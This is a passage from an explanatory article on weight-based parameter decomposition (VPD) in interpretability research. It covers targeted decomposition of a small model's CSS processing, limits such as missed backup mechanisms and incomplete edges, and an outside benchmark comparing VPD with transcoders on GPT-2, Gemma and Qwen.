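Vigouroux and Sharkey could work with a larger model because they decomposed only the weights it uses on chosen text. On this target text, the parts must reproduce the model's predictions without the remainder of the weights. On all other text, the remainder stays fully switched on, so it can hold everything the model doesn't need for the target text.

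They used this method to extract the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, the language for styling web pages. The extraction took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 parts. Running on these parts alone, the model still predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original model. On every other language they tested, the divergence was at least 2.

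The parts depend on the text used to find them. Decomposing the same four-layer model for the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts gave 77 parts, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on those prompts. If two mechanisms always run together in the target text, one part can represent both, and only more varied text would separate them. Full VPD also depends on its training text, though that text is much broader.

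The decomposition can also miss backup mechanisms, because the loss favours keeping only as many mechanisms as are needed to produce the output. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model with two copies of the same mechanism, and found preliminary signs of it in the CSS parts. Someone trying to erase a fact from a model could delete every part that seems to store it and still leave a copy behind.

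### What the parts leave unexplained

The importance network is a transformer with eight layers, each 2,048 numbers wide. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. At each position, it can use the whole text, including later tokens.

The adversarial test limits how much the importance network can distort the results, because a part marked as unneeded passes only if the model can do without it. But the importance network also contains the rules for when the model needs each part, and the graph leaves those rules out. A label such as "active on emoticons" is a researcher's guess at a rule, based on examples.

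The edges are also incomplete because, as with SAE features, an MLP layer's neurons (3,072 in this model) stand between earlier and later parts, and a single edge weight can't fully describe how one part affects another through them. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that nobody could calculate the model's output from their graphs alone.

They argue that unrelated circuits should interact little, since the network would otherwise make mistakes. To check, they measured how often pairs of parts strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs interacted weakly, but a few parts interacted with nearly all the others. One layer had so many interactions that its decomposition may be faulty.

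SAEs are used to find a short description of the activation vectors, and VPD to find a short description of the weights that each input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues say that researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. The rank of a part and how often the model needs it are only proxies for the simplicity of that computation, which nobody has a general way to measure.

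### An outside test on larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which one part was active and one text from a different part, and scored how often it picked the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.2. In the original 67-million-parameter model, VPD had done about as well as ordinary transcoders on this kind of test, once importances below 0.1 were ignored.

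| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Ignoring small importances did not lift VPD much above chance on the two larger models. Cao and colleagues also tested editing, by deleting the parts most closely tied to a chosen feature of the matrix's output and measuring how well the effect was confined to that feature. Edits with VPD were no more precise than deleting random parts, while edits with their own method were 2.7 to 6.7 times as precise.

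These results show that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models, but they don't rule out that it could work there. Cao and colleagues used the same loss settings for VPD on all three models, although its developers say some of these settings usually need careful tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues also used importance networks that were much smaller than the original one, with at most five layers.

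Their own method trains each part to help reproduce the output of its matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model. It switches the parts on and off with the features of a sparse dictionary. The parts can still read in any direction, but because the dictionary must also rebuild the residual stream, its features must again sum to the activation vector. In the animal example, sparsity would probably favour a dictionary of animals, with no separate feature to switch the size part on and off.

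### Two sets of variables in one subspace

None of these experiments tests whether parameter decomposition can recover two sets of variables that share a subspace. The closest is Vigouroux and Sharkey's illustrative toy network, which compresses five features into two dimensions and then reads them out again. The decomposition finds one part per feature in the readout matrix, so it can recover more reading directions than there are dimensions. But the five features are all of the same kind, unlike animals and attributes.

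Whether VPD would separate animals from attributes depends on how many circuits affect the output on the same input. Suppose one matrix feeds all 1,050 circuits of the large animal example. We could split it into one part per circuit, or into only fifty parts, each of which reads one attribute and writes to every circuit. If only the elephant and size circuits affect the output on some input, the model needs two parts under the first split and all fifty under the second, so VPD would favour one part per circuit. But if all fifty attribute circuits affect the output along with the elephant circuit, the model needs 51 parts under the first split and 50 under the second. The loss would then slightly favour the attribute parts, and "elephant" would have no part of its own.

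Separate parts would not remove every dense connection either. If an earlier layer uses one part per animal to write that animal's vector, the size part still has an edge from each of the thousand animal parts. These edges record each animal's size, which the network has to store somewhere, and every circuit that reads size through the same matrix can share them. Researchers could check this by training a small network to use both kinds of variable and comparing the parts VPD finds with the network's known circuits.
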